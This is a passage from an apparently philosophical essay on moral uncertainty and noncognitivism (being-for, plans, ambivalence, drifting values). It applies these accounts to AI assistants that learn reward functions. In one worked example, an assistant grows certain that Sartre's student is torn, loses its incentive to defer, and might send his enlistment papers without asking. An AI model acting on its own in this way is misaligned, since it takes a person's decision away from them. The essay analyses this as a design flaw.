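| She has no view that eating meat is wrong | She doesn't disapprove of eating meat | She isn't for blaming people for eating meat |
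| Not eating meat is wrong | She disapproves of not eating meat | She is for blaming people for not eating meat |
| Eating meat is not wrong | No description is left | She is for not blaming people for eating meat |

Andrew Sepielli saw that the extra structure also answers Smith's objection. Certitude is how strongly a person is for blaming, and importance is how severe the blame would be. Someone who is very sure that not paying taxes is a minor wrong is strongly for mild blame. Someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong is weakly for severe blame.

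Bykvist and Olson (2012) raise several objections in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*. Depression can make a person less inclined to praise charity work without making them less sure that it is good. A person can also be for or against blame for reasons unrelated to whether the act was wrong. A utilitarian might be certain that murder is wrong yet oppose blaming people for it because blame makes the world less happy. Someone threatened by a demon might be strongly for blame that they considered undeserved.

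Sepielli proposes a maximum for the scale. Just as a person should be certain that something or other will happen, they should be fully for either blaming or not blaming. Bykvist and Olson find this absurd because everyone either blames or doesn't, whatever they decide, so it is hard to see how anyone could be motivated to do one or the other. Also, someone strongly but not fully for blaming promise-breakers would have to be more for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. By the same reasoning, a person who wanted to be happy, but wanted freedom slightly more, would prefer "being happy or not being happy" to being happy.

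Even with a maximum, Sepielli would have to explain how degrees of being for compare with degrees of belief. One possible answer is Schroeder's theory that beliefs are also a kind of being for, so that believing it will rain is being for proceeding as if it will. All confidence would then be on one scale. Bykvist and Olson reply that the earlier objections would then apply to ordinary beliefs as well, so depression could make someone less sure of the weather. Noncognitivists would also lose one of their main reasons for distinguishing moral judgments from beliefs.

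Julia Staffel, who also works with Schroeder's attitude, has examined whether the standard arguments that credences should obey the rules of probability can be adapted to it. If they can, degrees of being for would have the right mathematical form, and a distribution over reward functions with larger and smaller penalties could represent them. But that would not settle how evidence should change them. Learning of the demon's threat changes how strongly someone is for blame, but the threat has no bearing on the moral question. A machine that judged Alice's moral confidence by her readiness to blame people would go wrong in the same way. If depression made her less ready to blame people, the machine would conclude that she had lost her convictions.

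### Hopes and wishes about right and wrong

Shiller argues that noncognitivist accounts of moral uncertainty are too narrow even if they succeed. A person who lies to spare their spouse distress may later hope that lying was right. Someone whose relative is being held by terrorists may wish it were permissible to pay the ransom, while believing it isn't. A committed consequentialist may still have the intuition that pushing a man in front of a trolley is wrong. Cognitivists can describe all these as familiar attitudes towards moral propositions. Noncognitivists have to say what each attitude is, what makes them all moral, and why every ordinary attitude seems to have a moral counterpart.

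Ridge's pairs of beliefs and desires can explain some of these cases, but indifference can't explain the others. Someone can wish that favouring their family over strangers weren't wrong without wishing that it had different effects or being unsure or indifferent. Schroeder's theory suggests that to hope lying was wrong is to hope for blame, but a person could hope that it was wrong without hoping that anyone, real or ideal, would blame them.

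The challenge counts against inventing a separate mechanism for doubt and leaving other moral attitudes unexplained, though it does not show that noncognitivism is false. A machine that assists people will encounter their moral hopes and regrets as well as their doubts. If it treats regret only as a sign that someone would have preferred a different outcome, it may misunderstand a person who would make the same choice again but still feels that they wronged somebody.

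### Plans that come in degrees

Gibbard identifies moral judgments with plans, which resemble beliefs more closely than desires do. Beddor explains that a person can coherently want both to spend the afternoon at the library and to stay at home, but can't coherently plan to do both. Someone with a plan also tends to treat the question as settled, much as someone with a belief does. Beddor proposes that Ava's credence that eating meat is wrong is the degree to which she plans to blame people who eat it. The severity of the blame represents importance, as it does in Sepielli's account.

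Beddor offers two theories of what it is to plan something to a degree. According to one, a plan is a belief about what one will do that also guides one's actions. A student who believes an oracle's prediction that they will fail an exam, but isn't trying to fail, therefore doesn't plan to fail. If Ava plans to degree 0.8 to blame meat-eaters, she has a credence of 0.8 that she will blame them, and this credence influences what she does.

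On this theory, moral doubt is a kind of doubt about oneself, and evidence could settle it. A machine that had watched Ava for years might predict her future blame better than she could. This is in tension with a point Beddor makes elsewhere in the paper. One reason noncognitivists give for denying that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing" is that a brain scan could show that I disapprove of stealing, but would be the wrong kind of reason to believe that stealing is wrong. A scan showing that Ava would later blame meat-eaters likewise seems to be the wrong kind of reason for her to believe that eating meat is wrong. Beddor could answer that a belief based on a scan wouldn't guide Ava's actions, any more than the student's does. But then the evidence would not have settled her moral question, and we would still need to know what could.

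The other theory draws on Michael Bratman's work on intention and treats a plan to do something as a set of dispositions to do it, to look for the means, and to avoid reopening the question. Dispositions come in degrees. One vase is more fragile than another, for example, if it breaks in a larger share of the cases in which somebody drops or strikes it. Likewise, Ava plans to degree 0.8 to blame meat-eaters if she shows these dispositions in 80% of the relevant cases.

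Simon Goldstein uses this theory to argue that a rational person's degrees of planning obey the axioms of probability. A degree of planning can't be less than zero, because a share of cases can't be. In every case, a person either does a thing or doesn't, has the means to do one or the other, and has no reason to reconsider, so the degree of planning "one or the other" is 1. Goldstein also argues that if A and B exclude each other, the share for "A or B" is the sum of their separate shares. Beddor concedes that much of this is debatable, but if it holds, it explains why moral and factual uncertainty have the same mathematics.

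Bykvist and Olson had already doubted that plans come in degrees. They argue that one plan can be more likely than another to survive a change in the person's beliefs, but that this is a difference in robustness, not in degree. Beddor may be able to avoid this objection, depending on which cases count. If cases in which Ava learns something new count, her 80% partly measures how easily she could change her mind, which Smith had distinguished from how confident she is.

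Beddor accepts that some moral indecision would remain no matter what Ava learned, and compares it to choosing between becoming a surgeon and becoming a philosopher. Someone could know every fact about both careers and still be undecided. In such cases the common assumption about noncognitivism is correct, and no further information would resolve the doubt. But people also make plans that depend on facts, such as buying groceries if the shop is open. These conditional plans give evidence a larger role in moral thinking than the surgeon example suggests.

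### Weights on worlds and norms

Gibbard represents the content of a normative judgment with pairs. Each pair combines a way the world might be with a complete system of norms or, in his later work, a complete plan. If we give the pairs weights that add up to 1, the result looks just like a probability distribution. Suppose Alice hasn't yet learned whether the bed nets work. She is also torn between a strict norm, which requires her to give the £20 if the nets would protect children, and a lenient one, which lets her spend it as she likes.

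| | Strict norm | Lenient norm |
|---|---|---|
| The nets work | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| The nets don't work | 0.12 | 0.08 |

She is obliged to buy the nets only in the top left cell, so her confidence that she ought to buy them is 0.48. If she learns that the nets work, she can rule out the bottom row, and her confidence rises to 0.48 / 0.80, or 0.6. More evidence about the nets would not change it further, because her relative weights on the two norms are the same in both rows.

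Schwarz, in *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty*, shows why a model of this kind needs weights on the norms as well as on the facts. He criticises Beddor's later proposal that a person's moral beliefs depend on their factual beliefs and actual preferences. Anyone who knew their own beliefs and preferences could then work out what they thought they ought to do, and would have no room for doubt. Schwarz suggests defining credences over factual and moral propositions together, with the same arithmetic a cognitivist would use. All the philosophical work would then be in explaining how this model could apply to a world without moral facts.

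According to Bykvist and colleagues, Ridge now holds that noncognitivists need no special explanation of certitude and can say exactly what cognitivists say about it. One common way to measure confidence is by what a person would risk. If Alice believed that wrongdoers suffer bad luck, we could measure how sure she was that keeping the money was wrong by how much she would give up to avoid the bad luck. The test works the same way whether her moral judgment is a belief or something more like a desire. Bykvist and colleagues argue that the account still faces severe difficulties that cognitivists avoid. For an assistant, the more important limitation is that the test measures Alice's doubt without resolving it, so a machine could become certain that her confidence was 0.6 while she remained unsure whether keeping the money was wrong.

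Evidence can also change the weights Alice gives the norms if her own attitudes connect the evidence to the norms. Suppose a friend of hers has thought about charity for years, and Alice considers it 80% likely that the friend would advise her to give if the strict norm is right, and 40% likely if the lenient one is. If the friend advises her to give, her confidence in the strict norm rises from 0.6 to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.16), or 0.75.

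A cognitivist would explain the 80% and the 40% by saying that the friend's opinions tend to follow the moral truth. A quasi-realist can use the same words, but would take them to express Alice's trust in her friend's judgment. In Beddor's terms, she has a conditional plan to blame herself more readily if the friend thinks she should give. Someone who trusted only their own conscience would hear the same advice and stay at 0.6. Cognitivists and noncognitivists still disagree about whether Alice or this other person has made a mistake about the evidence, or whether they just trust different people.

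This makes an ordinary assistance game a poor model of Alice's doubt, even though her weights have the form of a probability distribution. Suppose designers treat the two norms as possible reward functions and give them her weights, 0.6 for the strict norm and 0.4 for the lenient one. On the strict function, the nets are worth 2 more to her than dinner, and on the lenient one, dinner is worth 1 more than the nets. Alice goes out to dinner. With β = 1, the usual model of human choice gives this a probability of 0.12 under the strict function and 0.73 under the lenient one, so the machine lowers the strict norm's weight from 0.6 to about 0.2. But Alice may come home feeling guilty and as unsure as before. She doesn't regard her own dinner as evidence about what she owes to strangers. To represent her doubt correctly, the machine would have to keep it separate from its predictions of her behaviour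 and change it only in response to what she would accept as reasons.

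## Moral uncertainty as conflict between attitudes

Alice's guilt after dinner suggests another way to describe her doubt. She may be torn between two things she cares about, with no hidden answer for her or a machine to discover. The philosopher Nicholas Makins recommends this view of moral doubt to noncognitivists in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, published online in 2021.

### Wanting and not wanting the same thing

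Smith's challenge rests on the claim that desires vary only in strength and stability. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists measured attitudes as if this were true, asking people to mark one point on a scale from "bad" to "good" or from "dislike" to "like". In 1972, K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides separately. Separate measurements showed that people can feel strongly both ways about the same thing. Makins finds an early example in Plato. Leontius passes some corpses, longs to look at them, covers his eyes in disgust, and finally runs up to stare. A single scale would give him the same middle score as someone who didn't care either way.

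Makins calls a person ambivalent when they have some reason for each of two options and can't take both. A "reason" here is whatever motivates the person, whether or not it is a good one. Ambivalence increases as the opposing reasons become stronger and more evenly balanced. Makins gives no formula, but a simple one with these properties is the average strength of the two sides minus the difference between them. The strengths in this table are invented.

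| The option | Reasons for | Reasons against | Balance | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing blue socks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Telling a polite lie | 4 | 5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Committing murder for an inheritance | 4 | 10 | −6 | 1 |
| Leaving one's mother to fight in a war | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The reasons against murder are much stronger than the reasons against a polite lie. Murder also leaves less room for doubt, because the reasons against it far outweigh the reasons for it. The strength of the reasons can therefore represent importance, and a low level of ambivalence can represent certitude. Robustness is how stable that level is over time.

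### Sartre's student

The war example in the last row comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, published in 1946. During the Second World War, one of Sartre's students wanted to join the Free French Forces to fight the Nazis and avenge his brother's death. But the student was his mother's only surviving child, and his departure would have devastated her. Sartre described him as hesitating between two kinds of morality.

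A cognitivist would say that the student partly believes he ought to go and partly believes he ought to stay. Makins thinks "torn" describes the student better than "uncertain", which is how someone might feel about tomorrow's weather.

The example also counts against a rival proposal, that moral doubt is uncertainty about one's own desires. The student can be certain that he wants both to stay with his mother and to fight, and still not know what to do. Schwarz objected that Beddor's later account left no room for doubt in someone who knew their own beliefs and preferences. Makins's account leaves room for it, because such a person may know that their desires conflict. Makins adds that the rival proposal fits badly with a theory many noncognitivists accept, that people are motivated by their desires and not by beliefs about those desires.

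Knowing more about the consequences might not help the student either. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, imagines that the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, and argues that the choice would still be hard. Ruth Chang likewise argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that ignorance is not what makes such choices hard. Most philosophers who work on the subject agree, according to Wang, but a minority think there is always a best option and the chooser just doesn't know which it is.

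### Evidence and objections

Smith holds that a rational person's motivation grows with their certitude. If ambivalence is the noncognitivist's version of low certitude, it should weaken motivation, and Makins cites psychological studies in which it does. The more ambivalent people were about a diet, smoking or recreational drugs, the less well their attitudes predicted their intentions and behaviour. These findings make the account plausible, but they don't favour it over cognitivism, because someone who was merely unsure whether eating meat was wrong would also be less likely to give it up.

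One of the objections Makins answers is that beliefs can be ambivalent too. If ambivalence adds a dimension to desires, it also adds one to beliefs, so desires still have one fewer. Makins replies that noncognitivists only need desires to have as much structure as moral judgments, not as much as beliefs, and three dimensions are enough for that.

Another objection is that confidence belongs to a single judgment, while conflict is a relation between several attitudes. Makins answers that uncertainty matters in practice only if it gives someone reasons for options that exclude each other, so its practical importance also depends on a relation. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain, but would take an umbrella either way, has no difficulty deciding. His definition also covers moral doubts that call for no decision, such as whether an ancient general acted wrongly, because it includes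 reasons for having an attitude as well as reasons for acting. Someone may have reasons both to condemn the general and not to.

The account is for noncognitivists who deny that moral sentences can be true or false. Makins sets quasi-realists aside because their thin notions of truth and belief need separate treatment. He also leaves open how people should act when they are ambivalent. The usual advice is to choose the option with the highest expected score, but this requires a probability for each moral theory, and an ambivalent person may have none.

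### Objectives in place of theories

Decision theorists have long studied choices with several objectives, such as when a car buyer wants both safety and a low price and has to give up some of one for the other. In *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story*, Robinson and Steele (2022) argue that moral uncertainty has the same formal structure as a decision with several moral objectives, and that noncognitivists can use this to explain how moral uncertainty could be a desire-like state.

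An example in Makins (2025), *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, shows how close moral uncertainty is to conflict between attitudes. A lottery winner wants to give money away. They have a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, which favours the most effective charity, and 0.6 in a theory on which people have special duties to their relatives.

| The winner gives to | Impartial theory (0.4) | Family theory (0.6) | Weighted total |
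|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium, a charity | 1000 | 40 | 424 |
| Close relatives | 10 | 60 | 40 |

Now suppose that the winner isn't wondering which theory is true, but cares about both impartial benefit and family loyalty. The columns become two objectives, and the total for an option a is

V(a) = Σ wⱼ · uⱼ(a),

where uⱼ(a) is how well the option does on objective j, and wⱼ is that objective's weight. The totals are the same as before.

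One way to develop the analogy is to use these trade-off weights in place of credences, though Robinson and Steele's own version may differ in detail. A credence measures how likely a theory is to be correct, while a trade-off weight measures how much of one objective a person would give up to gain some of another. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the winner would accept a loss of 2 points in family loyalty for a gain of 3 points in impartial benefit. The fixed "credences" in Ecoffet and Lehman's agents could equally be trade-off weights, since nothing the agents observe changes them.

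On this reading, the student could resolve his doubt in two ways. He might stop caring about the war, so that its weight fell to zero, much as a cognitivist might become certain that a moral theory was false. Or he might decide that his mother mattered more while still caring about the war, which would settle what to do but wouldn't remove the conflict. Either way, he wouldn't have found out which objective was correct.

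Wang describes a real decision with this structure, about how far a donor's liver may travel. Sending livers further gives patients in every region a fairer chance, but the longer journey damages them. Bertsimas and colleagues used historical data to simulate hundreds of allocation policies and recorded the deaths, the travel distances and the differences in access between regions. They could rule out any policy that another policy matched or beat on every measure. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers, because they could not learn from further simulation how many extra deaths fairer access was worth.

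However, trade-off weights do not behave exactly like credences. If we multiply every score for impartial benefit by ten and divide its weight by ten, the winner makes all the same choices. Weights of 0.4 and 0.04 can therefore describe the same person, which is not true of credences. This brings back the problem with the choir and the insects, which have the same weighted total. To keep certitude separate from importance, a noncognitivist needs an independent way to fix the units. For instance, the units for each objective could reflect how strongly it would move someone who cared about nothing else.

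The two situations also differ in what a person gives up by choosing. Someone with two objectives who chooses one option gives up something they value, whereas someone unsure between two theories may give up nothing, if the theory they acted against was false. The student seems to fit the first description, because he would probably still regret not having fought even if he stayed and cared for his mother well.

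### A machine that finds the person torn

Suppose the student has a machine assistant that can send his enlistment papers. Let U be the value to him of sending them now, compared with doing nothing. U is 10 if he has settled on going, −10 if he has settled on staying, and 0 if he is torn. The assistant starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of these three cases.

Every day the assistant sees the student take a small step towards leaving, such as packing a bag, or towards staying, such as mending his mother's roof. Someone settled on leaving would take a step towards leaving on 90% of days, someone settled on staying would do so on 10%, and someone torn would do so on 50%. The student alternates between the two kinds of step. The last column of the table shows the incentive to defer, Δ, if a settled student would never give the wrong answer.

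| Days observed | Settled on going | Settled on staying | Torn | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 79% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 98.8% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 99.99% | 0.0004 |

After 20 days, the machine is almost certain about the student's attitudes, but he is as torn as he was at the start. Ordinary evidence has removed almost all of the machine's uncertainty about what he wants, which is a question of fact, but it hasn't affected his uncertainty about what to do.

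The machine now assigns almost the same value to sending the papers, doing nothing and asking him. If asking takes any effort, it won't ask, and whether he goes to war will depend on how its designers programmed it to break ties.

The designers mistakenly gave the torn student a value of 0, which is also the right value for someone who doesn't care. Wang argues that this mistake is built into agents that choose by optimising. A single score for each option can show that two options are equal, but not whether the person is indifferent or in conflict. Watching the student's daily steps wouldn't reveal the difference either, since an indifferent person would also step towards leaving on about half the days. The machine could do better by following Kaplan and asking separately how much the student wants to go and how much he wants to stay. He might answer 9 and 9, while an indifferent person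 might answer 1 and 1. To use those answers, the machine would need a model with more than one number for each option.

Designers could instead give the torn student's U a negative value, because sending the papers would take an important decision away from him. The machine would then leave them on the desk, but, as with the bed nets, uncertainty would not be its reason for waiting. Waiting is also not neutral, because the student stays with his mother as long as nobody sends the papers.

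According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjectivists, who are a kind of cognitivist, equate what is right with what some person or group approves of. On this view, if the student's own approval is what counts, the machine has learned the whole moral truth about his choice by finding that he approves of both options. Noncognitivists don't equate rightness with approval, so they can say that the machine has described the student accurately but has not answered his question.

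Even a correct prediction of the student's decision might not justify acting on it early. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a talk in which Chang argued that people faced with a hard choice can create a reason by committing themselves. On this view, committing to a life with Harry, rather than drifting into one, makes Harry the best partner for that person. The person has to make the commitment, even if a machine can predict it. If this is right, a machine that carried out the student's decision early would act before he had the reason that justified it. Those who doubt that a commitment can create a reason will see less wrong with acting early, although they may still object that nobody asked him.

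### Whether evidence can end the conflict

Evidence can still help a torn person decide. Suppose that going to war scores 10 for fighting the Nazis and 0 for the student's mother, and that staying scores 0 and 10. If w is the weight he puts on fighting and 1 − w is the weight he puts on his mother, he should go if w is above 0.5. His w wavers between 0.4 and 0.6, so he can't decide. Then he learns that the Free French would give him a desk job, which reduces the score for fighting from 10 to 2. Now he should go only if w is above 0.83, and he has never put it that high. He should therefore stay, even though he still has no fixed view of how much fighting matters compared with his mother.

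Whether a new consideration changes a person's preference depends partly on how much is already at stake. Makins (2023), in *The balance and weight of reasons*, distinguishes which option a person's reasons favour overall from how much those reasons weigh in total. Makins slightly prefers moving to Otley, a town in Yorkshire, to staying in London, and slightly prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate. An extra £100 would persuade him to choose chocolate but not to stay in London. Similarly, he says, seeing a coin land heads five times in a row should change the expectations of someone who has never seen it tossed much more than those of someone who has already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. So when a person is torn, small new considerations from an assistant will often settle minor matters but have no effect on serious ones.

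Facts can also change what someone cares about, and it is then harder to say whether the person has learned an answer. Makins suggests that if Leontius reflected that death is a natural part of life, his disgust might fade, and his ambivalence with it. But he presumably knew that already. A drug that dulled his disgust would have had the same effect without teaching him anything.

A cognitivist can say that reflection brings people closer to the moral truth and the drug doesn't, except by luck. A noncognitivist might say that Leontius would accept being changed by reflection but would object to being changed by a drug, just as Alice trusts one friend's advice more than another's. This seems right, but it relies on Leontius's attitude toward different ways of being changed, and that attitude might be in conflict too. If the student's doubts disappeared at a patriotic rally, he might not know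 whether the speeches had given him insight or merely stirred his emotions.

*The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* (2014) uses consistency and validity among attitudes to explain what an ethical argument could be if moral judgments aren't true or false. Suppose the student thinks that a friend in exactly his position ought to stay at home. If someone pointed out that he was treating the two cases differently, he would learn something about how his attitudes fit together, but not which one to change. Such arguments also apply less readily to conflicts between desires, because a person can coherently want both to go and to stay.

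People sometimes resolve hard choices without new evidence. Wang, who agrees with Chang on this point, holds that deliberation can take someone from having no preference to having one while everything they know stays the same. A cognitivist can still say that this person learned something by reflecting, as mathematicians do when they find answers without making new observations.

The difference affects how a machine should interpret the student's eventual decision to stay. If he has discovered an answer, staying was right all along, and the machine should treat his weeks of hesitation as ignorance. If his attitudes have changed, the machine was correct to conclude that he was torn, but that conclusion is now out of date. His behaviour is the same in both cases, so the machine can't tell which is true by watching him.

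### Being unsure and being torn

Cognitivists can accept nearly everything Makins says about the student and still deny that ambivalence is moral uncertainty. They can treat the two as different states, so a person may be in either, both or neither.

| | Torn | Not torn |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure what is right | The student, on a cognitivist's description | Someone who feels nothing for insects but suspects that they matter |
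| Sure what is right | Someone who breaks a solemn promise to save a life | Someone who refuses to commit murder for an inheritance |

The person who breaks a promise to save a life is a problem for Makins's view. If the reasons for breaking the promise have a strength of 10 and the reasons against have a strength of 6, the earlier formula gives an ambivalence of 4, which is more than for the polite lie. Yet this person may have no doubt that saving the life was right. Other formulas would give different numbers, but Makins says that people remain ambivalent to some degree even when one side clearly outweighs the other. The reasons against breaking the promise explain why the person feels bad about it, but they don't show that the person is unsure.

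The person who suspects that insects matter has the opposite combination, doubt without felt conflict. Makins could reply that this person has some reason to care about insects and some reason not to, and so is ambivalent about caring. But the only obvious reason to care is the suspicion that insects matter, which the account was supposed to explain. He replies differently to a similar case, in which someone has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival theory. He argues that hardly anyone outside moral philosophy thinks this way, and that noncognitivists can treat those who do as confused about what moral judgments are. That may be fair for credences in whole theories, but it is less convincing for a suspicion about insects, which people can have without knowing any moral theory.

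Lam and Sherman offer evidence from language that ambivalence and uncertainty are different states. They argue that people who are ambivalent about something despite having complete evidence cannot appropriately say that it "might" be so. They compare this kind of ambivalence to our attitude towards borderline cases of vague words. Someone who can see every hair on a man's half-bald head may hesitate to call him bald, but would not say that he might be bald. By this test, many ordinary moral doubts look like uncertainty, because it is natural for Alice to say that she might be obliged to buy the bed nets even when she knows all the relevant facts. A quasi-realist can try to explain why she talks this way. The noncognitivists Makins has in mind would find this harder, because they think that the sentence following "might" can't be true.

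In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on moral doubt, meta-ethics, and choice*, Makins (2022) treats moral doubt as partial belief in two papers and as ambivalence in another, and says that the right way to handle it depends on what moral judgments are. If people can be in either state, an assistant has to find out which one a person is in. For example, someone who suspects that insects matter might want to read about their nervous systems, while someone who has broken a promise to save a life has no use for more evidence and may only want help making amends.

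## Values that change or are still being formed

If Sartre's student finally decides to stay at home, a machine that spent 20 days becoming certain that he was torn will be certain of something that is no longer true. The machine interpreted the evidence correctly, but it used a model in which he had one fixed reward function, so it treated every old observation as information about the student as he is now. Designers can keep the probability distribution over reward functions and allow the correct one to change while the machine watches.

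### A taste that drifts

The simplest way to model the change is as a random step. In the earlier hotel example, the machine's initial belief about the booking's value, U, and the error in each observation both have a standard deviation of 40. Suppose U also changes between observations by a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. Statisticians call this a local level model, and *Gaussian Process Kernels for Popular State-Space Time Series Models* (2016) describes it as the simplest structural model of a time series.

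Let P be the variance of the machine's belief just before an observation, r the variance of the observation's error, and q the variance of the drift. An observation reduces the variance from P to Pr/(P + r), and the drift then adds q. The uncertainty stops falling when the two effects balance, so that P = Pr/(P + r) + q. Solving for P gives

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2.

*Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) uses the same formula to track how often events occur when the rate keeps changing. In the hotel example, r is 1,600 and q is 100, so P settles at about 453. The standard deviation falls from 40 to 30, 26 and 24, then levels off near 21. When the value was fixed, it had fallen to 5 after 63 observations and was still falling. If the mean is 10, the incentive to defer, Δ, now stays near 4.4.

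These numbers are only an illustration, and they depend on how fast the value drifts.

| Standard deviation of each step | Standard deviation of the belief, once settled | Δ at a mean of 10 | Error rate above which deferring is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a fixed value) | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.16 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 10 | 21.3 | 4.4 | 23% |
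| 20 | 32.0 | 8.4 | 31% |

In this model, the machine is always uncertain about U. But the person always knows U's current value, so the machine always learns something from their answer that it couldn't work out from the past. This uncertainty therefore differs from the unresolvable kind that failed to produce deference earlier.

Keeping the mean at 10 makes the repair look better than it is. A random walk doesn't tend to return to where it started, so U will usually end up far from zero. Once the machine's best guess reaches 40, Δ falls to 0.25, and the machine does better by not deferring to someone who errs 1% of the time. Designers could avoid this by assuming that tastes tend to return to a usual level.

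The drift also has to be real. A machine designed for drift gives less weight to old evidence. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) shows that its weights eventually match those of a simple average in which each observation counts for less as it ages. In the example, the ten latest reactions carry 92% of the weight. If the person's taste never changes, this machine's estimate will stay off by about 14, while a machine with the correct model would be off by about 5 after 63 observations.

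Researchers already use learning methods that allow for change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) trains language models on people's past comparisons and gives older ones less weight, assuming only a limit on how much preferences have changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps its learning steps the same size so that its estimate can follow a reward function that changes abruptly.

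### Preferences that differ every round

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, published in July 2026, allows preferences to change in any way from round to round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins and nothing the players do affects it. In each round, the person acts on a preference that only they can see, and the machine responds. The machine then observes the reward that the two share, but can't tell what a different response would have earned.

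The paper compares the players' total reward with what they could have earned from the best pair of fixed rules, chosen with hindsight. One rule sets how the person acts on each preference, and the other sets how the machine responds to each action. The paper gives learning algorithms for both players and proves that the players' total reward falls short of 63% (more exactly, 1 − 1/e) of this benchmark by an amount that grows roughly no faster than T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The shortfall per round therefore approaches zero over time. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the person announce a new rule, the shortfall grows only about as fast as √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share higher than 1 − 1/e unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

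This machine learns how to respond to each of the person's actions but never settles on a reward function. The person still has to act in every round to convey what they want at the time. The machine can become more certain about how to interpret the person without becoming more certain about what they will want next.

The guarantee no longer holds if preferences can depend on earlier play. Suppose a person may want a quiet, central or cheap hotel but has only two buttons to press, and the person and the machine score 1 whenever the machine picks the right kind. In hindsight, a fixed code for the two most common preferences would have succeeded in at least two-thirds of the rounds. But however the two players mix their strategies during play, the machine will identify at least one preference with a probability of no more than one half. An opponent who has watched them can choose that preference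 every time, so they lose at least one-sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play. That loss is measured against the full benchmark, but with five preferences and four buttons, the same argument shows that the players can be kept permanently below even 63% of it.

This result means that the guarantee doesn't cover anyone whose tastes respond to the machine's recommendations. It doesn't show that assistants must fail, because people don't choose their preferences to defeat an assistant. The model also assumes that people know their own preference in every round, and neither Alice nor the student does.

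### Values to discover and values to create

Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last in a series of essays arguing against objective moral truth, distinguishes two situations a person like Alice might be in. Her idealised values, what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed, may already exist for her to discover. Or her values may be under-defined, meaning that even all the facts about her wouldn't single out one set of values as hers.

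Gloor suggests imagining an ideal place to reflect. Alice would have a comfortable retreat, all the time she wanted, a very capable AI adviser, and simulated copies of herself that could consider the same ideas in a different order. If she always reached the same conclusion over many attempts, her idealised values would be there to discover. If she became confident of different conclusions on different attempts, or remained undecided, they would be under-defined. Gloor expects most people to be somewhere in between, because their conclusions could depend on the order of the arguments, the company they kept, or whether they had urgent problems. He compares this to getting fit. Marathon runners and sprinters are both fit, so someone with that goal has to choose which to become.

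| What is true of Alice | If she reflected many times from the same start | What a machine could learn by studying her |
|---|---|---|
| Her idealised values are there to discover | She would always reach the same answer | The answer |
| Her values are under-defined | She would favour the bed nets in 60% of runs, for example, and dinner in 40% | The 60% and the 40% |
| Her values drift at random | She would keep changing her mind without ever finishing | Roughly what she prefers now |

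A machine could assign a probability of 60% to the nets in any of these cases, but the number would mean something different in each. Lenman's account of moral doubt, in which Alice wonders what an improved version of herself would want, works best if there is an answer for her to discover. A drifting value fits neither of Gloor's situations well. It has no endpoint, so it can't represent an answer that Alice is approaching. It also differs from an under-defined value because there is a definite correct answer about what it is at every moment.

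From the outside, discovery can still look like drift, because people who reason well can't predict which way their next insight will move them. If they could, they would have moved already. But when the answer is fixed, the variances of a person's changes of mind can't add up to more than the variance of their initial doubt. If Alice's own doubt had a variance of 1,600, she could change her mind at most 16 times, with a variance of 100 each time, before the matter was settled. Someone whose values drift can keep making changes of that size indefinitely. A machine that mistakes discovery for drift will therefore go on expecting changes after they have stopped.

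### Whether making up one's mind is random

Moral judgments change in ways that look random. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people used a seven-point scale to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing someone, then rated them again about a week later. On the average dilemma, 49% changed their rating, typically by about two points, and 14% crossed the midpoint.

Two ratings can't show whether people's views have drifted or they answered unreliably. In the local level model, the difference between two observations taken k rounds apart has a variance of 2r + kq, where r is the variance of the noise in each answer and q is the variance of the drift per round. If unreliable answers are the only cause, people will disagree with themselves as much after a week as after a year, but if their views drift, the disagreement will grow over time. An assistant that asked the same question several times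 over a long period could estimate how much each contributes.

A person's earlier choices influence later ones, so making up one's mind doesn't fit either description. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people chose their favourite jam, researchers secretly switched it, and the people then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. People seem to work out what they like partly by looking at what they have chosen.

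The best-known evidence that choosing changes people's preferences is weaker than it looks. For about 50 years, psychologists have found that people who choose between two things they rated about equally later rate the chosen one higher. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn that many of these experiments have a serious flaw, which Chen and Risen identified. Ratings are imprecise, so the choice may simply reveal which option the person already liked better, and the later ratings would differ even if nobody's preferences had changed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, still conclude from later research that choosing does change preferences, mostly when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. That includes the preferences of people who haven't made up their minds.

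A machine that can't tell which way the student will decide may reasonably forecast a random step, but that describes the decision itself poorly. It will predict that the student is no more committed after deciding than before, and that he is as likely to move back towards going the next day as to become more settled. Gloor calls what the student has done "forming convictions", which involves making a view part of one's identity and guarding it against further change. To represent this, a model would need a step that depends on the person's reasons and makes later steps smaller.

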